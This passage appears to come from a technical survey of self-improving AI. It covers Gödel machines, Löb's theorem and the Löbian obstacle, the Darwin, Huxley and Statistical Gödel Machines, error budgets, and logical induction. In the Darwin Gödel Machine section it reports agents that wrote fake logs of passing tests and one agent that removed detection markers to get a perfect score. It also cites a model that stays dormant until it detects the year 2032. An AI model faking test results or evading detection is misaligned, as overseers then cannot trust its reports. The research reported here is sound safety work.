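2. The new one takes 300 steps, so each task takes 700 steps instead of 1,000.
3. After the switch, the machine has 999 million steps left and solves about 1,427,000 tasks. It would solve 1,000,000 if it never switched.
4. By the hardware axioms, no program can solve a task in fewer than 700 steps, and no rewrite takes less than a million steps to install. Waiting therefore only postpones the gain. A delay of 100 million steps would lose about 43,000 tasks.

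The first two steps are ordinary program verification. The machine doesn't need to work out what the tasks are about, because its answers stay the same.

Step 4 relies on a limit that the axioms for real hardware may not include. Without it, the proof must account for whatever the unmodified searcher might find later. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the negligible time it takes. But doubling the speed gains nothing if the searcher would never find another useful rewrite, so the machine also needs some reason to expect one.

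*Goedel Machines* gives another example in which the reward per step is limited. The machine starts out running AIXItl, which earns nothing during its long setup. The axioms imply that pressing a lever gives the maximum reward at every step. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the setup and press the lever, because nothing it could find later would earn more per step and every step of waiting loses reward. In a world this simple, the machine may also delete its proof searcher.

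### A new exploration habit

Now suppose the rewrite changes what the machine tries. The plant has 30 annual runs left and earns 0.7 per run, or 21 in total. The new program would try 210 degrees for one run and keep that temperature if the yield improves. The set $M$ contains three environments. In one, the hotter schedule earns 0.8 every time, for a total of 24. In another, it earns 0.5, so the machine goes back to the old schedule and ends with 20.8. In the last, the heat destroys the plant and the total is 0.

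If the axioms only list these environments, the machine can't prove the target theorem, because the proof has to hold whichever environment is real, and the rewrite gains 3 in one but loses 21 in another.

If the axioms also give probabilities, the machine can compare the averages. With a 10% chance that the hotter schedule is better and a 90% chance that it is merely worse, the new habit is worth 21.12. Postponing the test by a year is worth 21.11, and never testing is worth 21, so the machine should test now. Moving one percentage point from "merely worse" to "destroys the plant" lowers the value of testing to 20.91, and the machine should then keep the old schedule. Schmidhuber is right that a Gödel machine can weigh exploration against safe rewards in a principled way, but its choice here depends on a single percentage point in the axioms.

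To prove that switching programs beats waiting, the machine usually needs an upper bound on the value of waiting. The universal prior would supply probabilities, but the machine generally can't prove such a bound under it. For a robot that has to find hidden fuel depots, Schmidhuber instead assumes the Speed Prior, which gives little weight to environments that take a long time to compute and allows computable predictions that are close to optimal.

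### Improvements that nobody can prove

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list has true statements that cannot be proved within it. Some of these may concern useful rewrites, which the machine will ignore, along with rewrites whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber was not worried by this in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, because "humans cannot do much either" without a proof.

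Schmidhuber has a good answer to one version of the objection, that Rice's theorem limits a machine to proving trivial improvements. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of input-output behaviour. It concerns all programs at once and allows unlimited running time, while a Gödel machine has to prove something about particular programs over a limited life. The sorting subroutine shows that such proofs can exist.

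The comparison with humans is less convincing. People often improve programs without proofs, by trying a new version on a few tasks and withdrawing it if it fails. Schmidhuber could reply that the machine can do this too, since it can prove that a trial has a higher expected reward, as in the plant example. That works if the axioms contain suitable probabilities. But engineers are often right that a change will help, even though they can seldom derive this expectation from a complete list of assumptions.

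The machine also needs a proof to change its program but not to keep it, even though the old program's future may be just as uncertain as the new one's. When it can't prove anything about either, it keeps the program its designer first installed.

### Löb's theorem

A useful rewrite will often keep a proof searcher so that the machine can continue to improve. To justify such a rewrite, the machine has to show that its successor will make good decisions, including decisions based on proofs that neither has found yet. A human observer might argue that the successor's decisions are good because it acts only on what it proves and what it proves is true. The machine, however, has trouble showing that what its successor proves is true.

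The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Then

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

$T$ can prove that $\varphi$ is true if $T$ proves it only when $T$ does prove $\varphi$. When $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ means that $T$ is consistent. So if $T$ proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

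The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". If $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves that it proves $\psi$, and so it proves $\varphi$. This argument can be formalized in $T$, so $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$". By assumption, $T$ also proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". Together these give "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$", which is equivalent to $\psi$. So $T$ proves $\psi$, and therefore proves $\varphi$.

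### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) apply this to agents that build successors. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, so that the same design repeats like tiles on a floor. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give a compact version of the argument in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

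Their agent has a fallback action for every observation. It takes a different action only if it has a proof in $T$ that the action's expected utility is at least as high. Suppose it considers installing a successor that follows the same rule, uses the same $T$, and has fallback actions at least as good as its own. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will always take either its fallback action or an action that $T$ proves to be at least as good.
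2. If $T$ proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its fallback actions, which are at least as good as mine.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proved step 2 for every action, it would also prove that every action, however disastrous, is at least as good as the fallback. A consistent $T$ that describes the world correctly can't prove this, so the agent can't use this argument to justify the successor, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. Checking that the successor obeys the same restrictions doesn't help, since that only confirms step 1.

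The agent could avoid the problem if it could predict and check each of the successor's actions. But an agent usually builds a successor to solve problems it hasn't solved itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, which requires a theory of trust to allow for successors whose actions the agent can't predict.

Adding step 2 to $T$ as an axiom makes $T$ inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed eventually, no matter when or by whom. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have a proof that it will be pressed later. The agent concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it may leave the button alone. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never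 pressed. An agent that uses the standard axioms of set theory can't complete this argument and has to press the button immediately. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must also avoid this paradox.

### What this means for the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine fits this picture, except that its fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't approve another Gödel machine that uses the same axioms. They also argue that it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing unchanged, because it can't rule out that its own formal system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the unmodified machine might later "prove" that some rewrite is good and happen to pick the best possible policy.

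This second conclusion is too broad. In the lever example, the axioms limit the reward any policy can earn, and waiting loses at least one step's reward, which no later choice can recover. The machine can therefore prove that switching is strictly better without relying on its own future proofs. The same is true of the sorting subroutine, with its lower limit of 700 steps. The obstacle applies when the value of switching or waiting depends on later proofs and no such limit is available, which is the normal situation for a machine meant to keep improving.

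Schmidhuber's theorem and the Löbian obstacle are compatible. Any proof of a target theorem covers all later rewrites, as Schmidhuber claims, but such a proof may not exist because it has to cover them.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy gives each successor a weaker formal system. $T_0$ is the standard axioms of set theory, and $T_{n+1}$ is $T_n$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can complete the argument for a successor that uses $T_6$, which can do the same for one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites the agent reaches $T_0$ and cannot justify another rewrite this way. A higher starting number allows more rewrites, but the designer has to fix the limit in advance, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

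Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems without this limit, in which each $T_n$ proves that certain theorems of the next system, $T_{n+1}$, are true. An agent can then justify rewrites indefinitely. This works only for theorems of the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$", where a computer can check $\psi(\ell)$ for any given $\ell$. For example, $\psi(\ell)$ can be "up to time $\ell$, the AI has not destroyed the world" if the environment is computable.

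Comparisons of discounted reward qualify too. Let $\gamma_t$ be the discount weights, and let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the expected rewards at step $t$ under the new action and the fallback, all between 0 and 1. The new action is at least as good exactly when, for all $m$ and $n$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t a_t + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t b_t$$

The left side counts the new action's reward up to step $m$ and assumes the maximum reward after that. If the new action were worse, the inequality would fail for some finite $m$ and $n$. Fallenstein and Soares require all the quantities, including the total discount weight, to be computable rational numbers. The method also covers only claims that the new action is at least as good, because a claim that one infinite sum is strictly larger has a different logical form. It therefore suits Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem,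 which uses $\ge$ instead of $>$ and lets the machine make changes that do no harm, even if they bring no improvement.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. Christiano and others designed such a system to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

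In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, because any behaviour it could get by modifying itself is also available without modification. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

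The other version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets \$10 for two greens, \$5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that its other choice is red is more than 2/3, it will press red, although two greens would pay more. To prove that this agent won't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that such failures don't occur. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable and try to replace it with more realistic ones.

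These results show when an agent has no reason to change itself, but a Gödel machine must identify which changes are improvements. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, a subroutine that gives the same output in half the time adds no value. Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, provides another form of self-trust that is also weaker than proof.

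### Has anyone built one?

No full Gödel machine appears to exist as of December 2026. In the 2013 interview, Steunebrink said that work on an implementation was ongoing. He had written a programming system called Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and change its own code and internal state, and can start doing so at about 50 million points per second. He regarded this part of the problem as solved. He was still working out how to describe the system's exact behaviour in a form the system itself could reason about, and named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He doubted that anyone could just start a Gödel machine and wait, and expected that people would have to test and correct such systems as they grow, much as they do with children.

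*Goedel Machines* ends with the practical question of which theorems to add to the initial axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove everything from scratch. Learned theorem provers could now help a machine verify a faster subroutine, but they would still be limited by Löb's theorem.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, presents a coding agent that improves its own code and, according to the paper's title, approximates the optimal self-improving machine. The agent relies on test results where the original Gödel machine requires a proof.

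## Self-improving systems that accept test results instead of proofs

Several recent systems named after the Gödel machine, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, estimate the value of a rewrite by running it. Most are coding agents, so the expected reward is the share of programming tasks an agent solves, and a trial is one attempt at one task. These trials are quick and harmless, and an agent can make thousands. The results are hard to interpret because a high score may be luck, and it may not predict how well the agent will go on improving itself.

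### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave up proofs in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Even a change that seems sure to help, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, can confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup.

Each agent in their system consists of a language model, which never changes, and the code around it, which determines the agent's prompts, tools and way of working. The search starts with a single agent that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats this loop:

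1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. High-scoring agents with few working children are the most likely choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. Let the parent read the logs of its own test attempts and propose a new feature.
3. Let the parent add the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

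The child doesn't have to score higher than its parent to enter the archive. Zhang and colleagues keep weaker agents because a feature that lowers the score now may make a later improvement possible. The archive also lets the search recover from mistakes by returning to an earlier agent. Unlike a Gödel machine, the agents can't change the loop itself.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. Two simpler versions did worse, one in which the original agent made all the modifications and one in which each new agent built only on the latest one. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

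The scores are noisy. With 10 tasks, the one-sided Hoeffding margin at 95% confidence is 39 percentage points. If 80 agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and each takes a separate test of 200 tasks, the highest score will still be about 59% on average. Luck of this size can't explain a rise of 30 points, but it can easily put the wrong agent first among several similar ones.

An agent can also raise its score without getting better at the task. Some agents wrote fake logs of running and passing tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to reduce such false reports, which they detected using special markers in the logs. One agent got the maximum score of 2.0 by removing the markers, which the researchers discovered by inspecting its code. More trials would not have revealed the problem, because the agent scored 2.0 every time.

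### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that this assumption often does not hold. An agent may score well and still produce poor descendants.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Ideally, the search would use the score that the best agent in each clade will eventually reach. It estimates this from the share of all test attempts in the clade that have succeeded so far. Suppose each agent is tested on 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30 and its two children solve 20 and 16, while agent B solves 24 and its children solve 33 and 36. The clades have success rates of 37% and 52%, so the search favours modifying B, although A has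 the higher score.

The machine also chooses separately when to create an agent and when to test one, and it tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a poor agent after a few failures. On a sample of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, its best agent solved 56.7% after 517 processor hours, compared with 53.3% after 1,231 hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On a similar sample from Polyglot, the figures were 30.5% after 347 hours and 27.1% after 2,385 hours. The differences in score are about two tasks on each benchmark and could easily be chance, but the evidence that the method saves time is much stronger.

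Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that an agent with exact knowledge of each clade's future could act as a Gödel machine would. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance counts, that proofs use no resources, and that every self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget. These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard, since the original machine earns rewards throughout its life and has to use its own resources to search for proofs. In practice, the exact value of a clade is unknown, so the system uses a success rate estimated from trials, with no guarantee of how close the estimate is.

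### An error budget for repeated changes

Neither system limits the probability of adopting a harmful change, but the Statistical Gödel Machine proposed by Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *SGM* does. It runs the current program and a proposed replacement with the same random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices). Each seed gives one difference in reward, and the machine accepts the replacement only if a statistical test certifies that the average difference favours it.

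One such test uses the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent differences between $a$ and $b$ with an average of $\hat\mu$, the lower bound on the true average at confidence $1-\delta$ is

$$\hat\mu - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The machine accepts the change if this lower bound is above zero. With 30 seeds, $\delta = 0.05$ and differences between −1 and 1, the average gain has to exceed 0.45.

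The other main test uses e-values. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the change is no improvement. For a difference $X_i$ between −1 and 1, Wu and colleagues use

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda X_i$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The product of the e-values is a betting wealth like that of the monitor that bets against a certificate, except that the bet is now that the change is an improvement. If it isn't, the wealth has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever growing from 1 to $1/\delta$, so the machine can check after every seed and stop as soon as the wealth is high enough. With $\delta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and a gain of 0.1 on every seed, this takes 25 seeds. But setting $\lambda$ to 1, as Wu and colleagues do, is risky, because a single difference of −1 reduces the wealth to zero for good.

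A limit on each test is not enough for a machine that keeps changing itself. If it tests 100 harmful changes, each with a 5% chance of passing, it will almost certainly accept at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget $\delta$ for $B$ rounds and give round $t$ the share

$$\delta_t = \frac{\delta}{t\,(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1B)}$$

The probability of ever accepting a harmful change is at most $\delta$, the sum of the shares. The table shows a budget of 0.1 over six rounds and the average gain that Hoeffding's test requires with 30 seeds when differences lie between −1 and 1.

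| Round | Share of the budget | Total so far | Gain required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0408 | 0.0408 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.0204 | 0.0612 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.0136 | 0.0748 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.0102 | 0.0850 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.0082 | 0.0932 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.0068 | 0.1000 | 0.58 |

The required gain rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the share. The shares in rounds 1 and 6 differ by a factor of six, but the required gains differ by only a quarter.

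To save trials, the machine can first screen each proposal with a few seeds and run the full test only on promising ones. Wu and colleagues suggest drawing on the budget only for full tests, so that the first full test is allotted 0.0408 whichever round it happens in. They compared this rule with the ordinary schedule by adding an artificial gain of 4 percentage points to every full test. Under the new rule, the machine ran full tests in rounds 1, 5 and 6, accepted the first change and used 0.0748 of the budget. Under the ordinary schedule, it ran them in rounds 3 to 6, accepted nothing and used 0.0388.

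This comparison overstates the benefit. Both schedules assign 0.0408 to a full test in round 1, but the run with the ordinary schedule happened not to have one in that round. If the first full test came in round 3, the new rule would lower the required gain only from 0.54 to 0.46.

The e-value version has a more serious flaw, because the machine carries its wealth over from one proposal to the next. Suppose a good change gains 0.2 on each of 30 seeds, which raises the wealth to 237. If the next proposal loses 0.05 on each of 30 seeds, the wealth is still 51, far above the threshold of 10, so the machine accepts a harmful change. The theorem meant to prevent this holds only as long as no proposal is a real improvement. Resetting the wealth to 1 for every proposal and requiring it to reach $1/\delta_t$ would repair the guarantee.

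### What the tests accepted and rejected

Wu and colleagues tried the method on image classification, two reinforcement learning tasks and a mathematical optimisation problem. They based their reported decisions on lower confidence bounds, so the flaw in the e-value version doesn't affect those decisions.

| Task | Proposed change | Seeds | Average result before and after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
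| CIFAR-10 (images) | Smaller training batches | 25 and 30 | 85.5% to 87.9% correct | Accepted |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | Minor changes in rounds 1–5 | 6 | Gains of at most 0.25 points | Rejected |
| CIFAR-100 | New weight decay and weight averaging in round 6 | 30 | 56.05% to 61.56% correct | Accepted |
| CIFAR-100 | Further changes in rounds 7–10 | 6 to 30 | Losses of 0.40 to 1.57 points | Rejected |
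| ImageNet-100 (images) | A different way of blending training images | 12 | 76.65% to 72.62% correct | Rejected |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | Eight sets of learning settings | 19 each | Reward of 493.4 to 447.7 | All rejected |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | Settings chosen by hand as a starting point | 19 | Reward of −479.5 to 33.7 | Accepted |
| Rastrigin (finding a minimum) | One changed search setting | 80 to 100 | About 21.4 to 20.8 (lower is better) | Accepted twice, rejected once |

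The ImageNet-100 result is the best argument for a second test. The change seemed to gain 2.9 points in screening, which used four seeds and 50 passes through the training data, so a system relying on that test alone would have adopted it. With 12 seeds and 120 passes, the change lost 4 points.

The CartPole result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test would have rejected even a perfect program. The maximum reward is 500, so no change could improve on the existing program by more than 6.6, or 0.013 of the scale. With 19 seeds, the test subtracted at least 0.70 of the scale from the measured gain. Certifying the largest possible gain would take about 54,000 seeds. Three of the eight proposals also repeated earlier ones. The second and sixth had the same settings and results, but the lower bound fell from −0.860 to −0.933 because the later round had a smaller share of the budget.

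Whether a change is accepted depends on the assumed range of accuracy differences. Two accuracies can differ by up to 100 points in either direction. Over that range, Hoeffding's margin for 30 seeds would be at least 39 points, far more than the 5.5-point gain on CIFAR-100. The reported margin of 5.2 points would require the differences to span no more than about 27 points.

In LunarLander, Wu and colleagues set the limit at 600, but one seed gained 1,344.8. The average gain was 513.2, or 0.86 of the limit, but they report a scaled average of 0.71. The program therefore probably counted every gain above 600 as 600. If so, the test certifies only that the average of the *capped* differences is positive. If the program also caps losses, a change that usually helps a little but occasionally loses 10,000 could pass.

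For the Rastrigin problem, the permitted error was between 30% and 35%. Two tests with 80 seeds had the same averages, but one passed with a lower bound of +0.003 and the other failed with −0.004. Because the permitted error was so high, the accepted changes are only weakly supported.

### When self-modification preserves learning

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that an agent can harm itself even if it proves that every change raises its utility. The agent calculates utility from a finite set of data, for example from how well its current model fits the examples it has seen. It can always improve the fit by making the model more flexible, until the model fits any data and no longer predicts anything new. Each proof correctly shows that the score on old data rises, but not that future performance will improve.

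They measure flexibility by the VC dimension of a class of models, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. They prove that the agent keeps a guarantee of being able to learn, whatever the distribution of the data, exactly when a single finite limit covers the VC dimension of every class its changes could lead to. This applies whether the agent changes its representation or its architecture. Without such a limit, changing the training algorithm can't restore the guarantee.

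Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. A change must keep the model within a class of limited VC dimension $K$, which the designer fixes in advance. It must also reduce the error on a separate validation set by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$. Here $\tau$ is the real improvement the designer wants from each change, and $\varepsilon_V$ allows for chance. With $n_V$ validation examples and a probability $\delta_V$ that the guarantee fails, $\varepsilon_V$ is roughly

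$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta_V)}{n_V}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta_V$, the measured error of *every* model in the class is then within $\varepsilon_V$ of its true error, so each accepted change reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. An agent that starts with a true error of 0.40 can then accept at most 30 changes if the best model in the class has a true error of 0.10 and $\tau$ is 0.01.

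This protection takes a lot of data. With $K = 100$, $\delta_V = 0.05$ and 10,000 validation examples, a change has to reduce the measured error by about 0.21, ignoring constants. With a million examples, a reduction of 0.03 is enough. For an agent with up to 100 kilobytes of code, the code's length only guarantees that the VC dimension is at most about 800,000. Getting $\varepsilon_V$ down to 0.1 would then take about 80 million tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

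In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent without a cap ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one that used both gates. Large neural networks often predict well even when such bounds are uninformative, so an agent that exceeds the cap loses its guarantee but may still perform well. Wang and colleagues expect the risk to build up over hundreds of changes. Their experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would in a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

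### Can statistics support a billion changes?

In 2013, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argued that tests are unsuitable for justifying self-modifications that could fail catastrophically, such as changes to the code that represents the agent's goals. The worry is that each change in a long series adds an independent chance of disaster. If that chance is one in a billion, an agent has only a 37% chance of surviving a billion changes. For a 99% chance of surviving them all, the risk per change has to be about one in 100 billion.

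The risk of error doesn't accumulate in this way with proofs. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false, and the agent checks every proof correctly, the chance that any of a billion proofs misleads it is still at most 1%. Yudkowsky thought proofs might suit early self-modifications because those changes take place inside a computer chip, which behaves very predictably.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, objected in the comments that statistical methods can also give failure probabilities as low as $10^{-100}$. Yudkowsky replied that, in general, this would take about $10^{100}$ trials. Steinhardt answered that far fewer are enough to show, with that level of confidence, that two averages differ by at most 0.01. Both were right, but they were talking about different quantities. The table compares these for independent trials with rewards between 0 and 1.

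| What the agent wants to establish | Trials for an error probability of 5% | Trials for an error probability of $10^{-100}$ |
|---|---|---|
| The expected reward to within 0.01 | 18,445 | 1.2 million |
| That failures are rarer than one in a million | 3 million | 230 million |
| That failures are rarer than one in $10^{100}$ | $3 \times 10^{100}$ | $2 \times 10^{102}$ |

The number of trials a test needs grows only logarithmically as the allowed error probability shrinks, but it grows in proportion to the rarity of the failures the test must rule out. A self-improving system can therefore divide its error budget among a billion comparisons of average reward and run a reasonable number of trials for each. It still can't detect a disaster that is too rare to appear in those trials.

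Steinhardt argued more generally that nobody can prove anything about a problem with no structure. If a problem has enough structure for strong proofs, he thought it unimaginative to assume that statistics can't use that structure too. The randomised check for matrix products supports this. If a product is wrong, each check with a random vector of zeros and ones detects the mistake with probability at least 1/2, so 333 independent checks reduce the chance of missing it to below $10^{-100}$. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that some mathematical problems allow this. But the statistical guarantee depends on a theorem about matrices, which gives the figure of 1/2.

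The point doesn't hold for tests that only check a program's outputs. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer for exactly one of $2^{64}$ possible inputs. The mistake may be obvious in the code, and a proof attempt would fail at the line containing it, but a million random tests would almost certainly miss it.

Jonah Sinick, another participant, questioned whether the risks have to add up. If the probability of disaster is 0.01 for the first change, 0.001 for the next, and so on, the total stays below 2%. The arithmetic is right, but the argument needs a way to reduce the risk with each change. Making each test ten times as reliable as the last takes only about 11,500 extra trials each time if the tests compare average reward to within 0.01, but ruling out a rate of rare disasters that is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

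Steinhardt suggested supermartingales, which also serve as certificates for policies. Benja Fallenstein explained the idea with a quantity between 0 and 1 that measures how healthy the agent is, where 0 means a permanent catastrophe. If each change keeps the expected value at least as high as the current value, an agent that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, however many changes it makes. Fallenstein thought this restated the goal without showing how to achieve it. Steinhardt partly agreed, but thought the restatement was useful because it suggests rules for acting, such as taking a risk only if the agent expects to learn enough to reduce later risks.

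Under the two-gate rule, statistical risk doesn't accumulate. The rule's guarantee depends on a single event, that the validation set is representative for every model in the class. If this event has a probability of 95%, there is at least a 95% chance that all accepted changes are improvements, whether the agent considers ten changes or a billion. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong if he meant that statistical methods must add a separate risk with every change.

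But the rule requires future data to come from the same distribution as the validation set. Yudkowsky made this objection to Steinhardt's proposal, arguing that every change of context breaks a guarantee based on testing. He said he would accept a failure probability of $10^{-100}$ from any method whose assumptions were true, but he doubted that the assumptions would hold. A proof that two sorting subroutines always give the same output needs no assumption about which inputs will come up, because it covers all of them. It does assume that the hardware works, and another commenter pointed out that real hardware fails far more often than once in $10^{100}$ runs. Yudkowsky suggested proving that the program still works if any single instruction goes wrong, so that only several simultaneous faults could cause a disaster.

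The proof loses this advantage when the change is a new prompt or tool in a coding agent. Whether the change helps depends on how a language model responds to it and which tasks the agent is given, and nobody has reliable axioms for either.

Researchers are trying to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a problem that random tests on current data would never reveal. Hilton considers examining the model's internal workings more promising, and has tested such methods on small language models with one to four layers.

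## Estimating reward by reasoning that falls short of proof

Sometimes the premises determine a policy's value, but the proof would take too long to find. For example, the hidden lock's manual defines the code as the last 20 binary digits of the smallest prime factor of a 600-digit number. An agent that can't factor the number can't prove what the code is.

The agent can still estimate the reward by reasoning. If the number is odd, its factors are odd too, so the code must end in 1, which rules out half of the sequences. The agent knows no shortcut for finding the other 19 digits, and large primes are spread almost evenly over the possible endings, so it can reasonably value each remaining sequence at 1/524,288. This isn't the true value of any sequence, and the agent will revise it as soon as it finds the factor.

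Standard probability theory doesn't permit such an estimate, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. The manual implies the code, so an agent certain of the manual would have to be certain of the code without doing any calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presents a theory of uncertainty about logic, such as not knowing the 87,653rd digit of π, which an agent can resolve just by thinking. It separates this from uncertainty about the world, such as not knowing how a coin landed, which requires observation.

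### Prices on unproved statements

Logical induction gives each statement $\varphi$ in a formal language a probability $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ on day $n$. This probability is the price of a share that pays \$1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing otherwise. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. Traders are programs that decide each day, in polynomial time, which shares to buy or sell at the current prices.

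The value of a trader's shares depends on which unproved statements are true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) considers their value in every outcome still consistent with the proved statements. A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit over time while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

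Many properties follow from this one condition. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be a series of provable statements that a program can write down quickly. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

even if the theorem prover needs far longer than $n$ days to prove $\varphi_n$. To see why, suppose the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ kept falling below 0.90. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect \$1 and then buy another. Each purchase would earn at least 10 cents, and the trader would never have more than 90 cents at risk, so its profit would grow without limit. The price can therefore be below 0.90 only finitely often, and the same argument works for any level below 1. (The full proof also has to respect a technical condition, that a trader's orders change continuously with the prices.)

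Suppose $\varphi_n$ states that the $n$-th schedule in a numbered family earns at least 0.7 in the plant's model. If every $\varphi_n$ is provable, the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even if proving $\varphi_n$ takes $2^n$ days.

Where no efficient program can find a pattern, a logical inductor's prices approach the right frequency. For example, if nobody can quickly predict distant binary digits of π, the price of "the $2^n$-th digit is a 1" approaches 1/2. Logical inductors also learn to trust their own future prices, whereas Löb's theorem stops an agent that relies on proofs from trusting its future proofs in general.

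Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can calculate such prices. For any single trader, there are prices at which it would make no trades. Their algorithm combines traders into one, adding more each day, and sets prices that leave the combined trader almost nothing to gain.

### From prices to expected reward

An agent could use these prices to estimate the value of a policy in a model. It would look up the price of "the value is at least $k/m$" for each $k$ from 1 to $m$ and take the average:

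$$\hat V_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbb{P}_n\bigl(V^{\pi} \ge k/m\bigr)$$

Suppose the new schedule's shares for 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 cost \$0.99, \$0.95, \$0.80, \$0.30 and \$0.01. The average price is \$0.61, and because the steps are 0.2 wide, the estimate of the value lies between 0.61 and 0.81. Finer steps narrow the range. The feedback comes from calculations, such as computing the values of shorter schedules, so the agent doesn't have to run the plant. But the prices concern the value in the model, so the agent still has to assume that the model is right.

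Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee has no deadline, so prices could be arbitrary for the first billion days without violating it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", with poor bounds on how fast it converges. It also doesn't select which statements are worth thinking about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a particular task needs.

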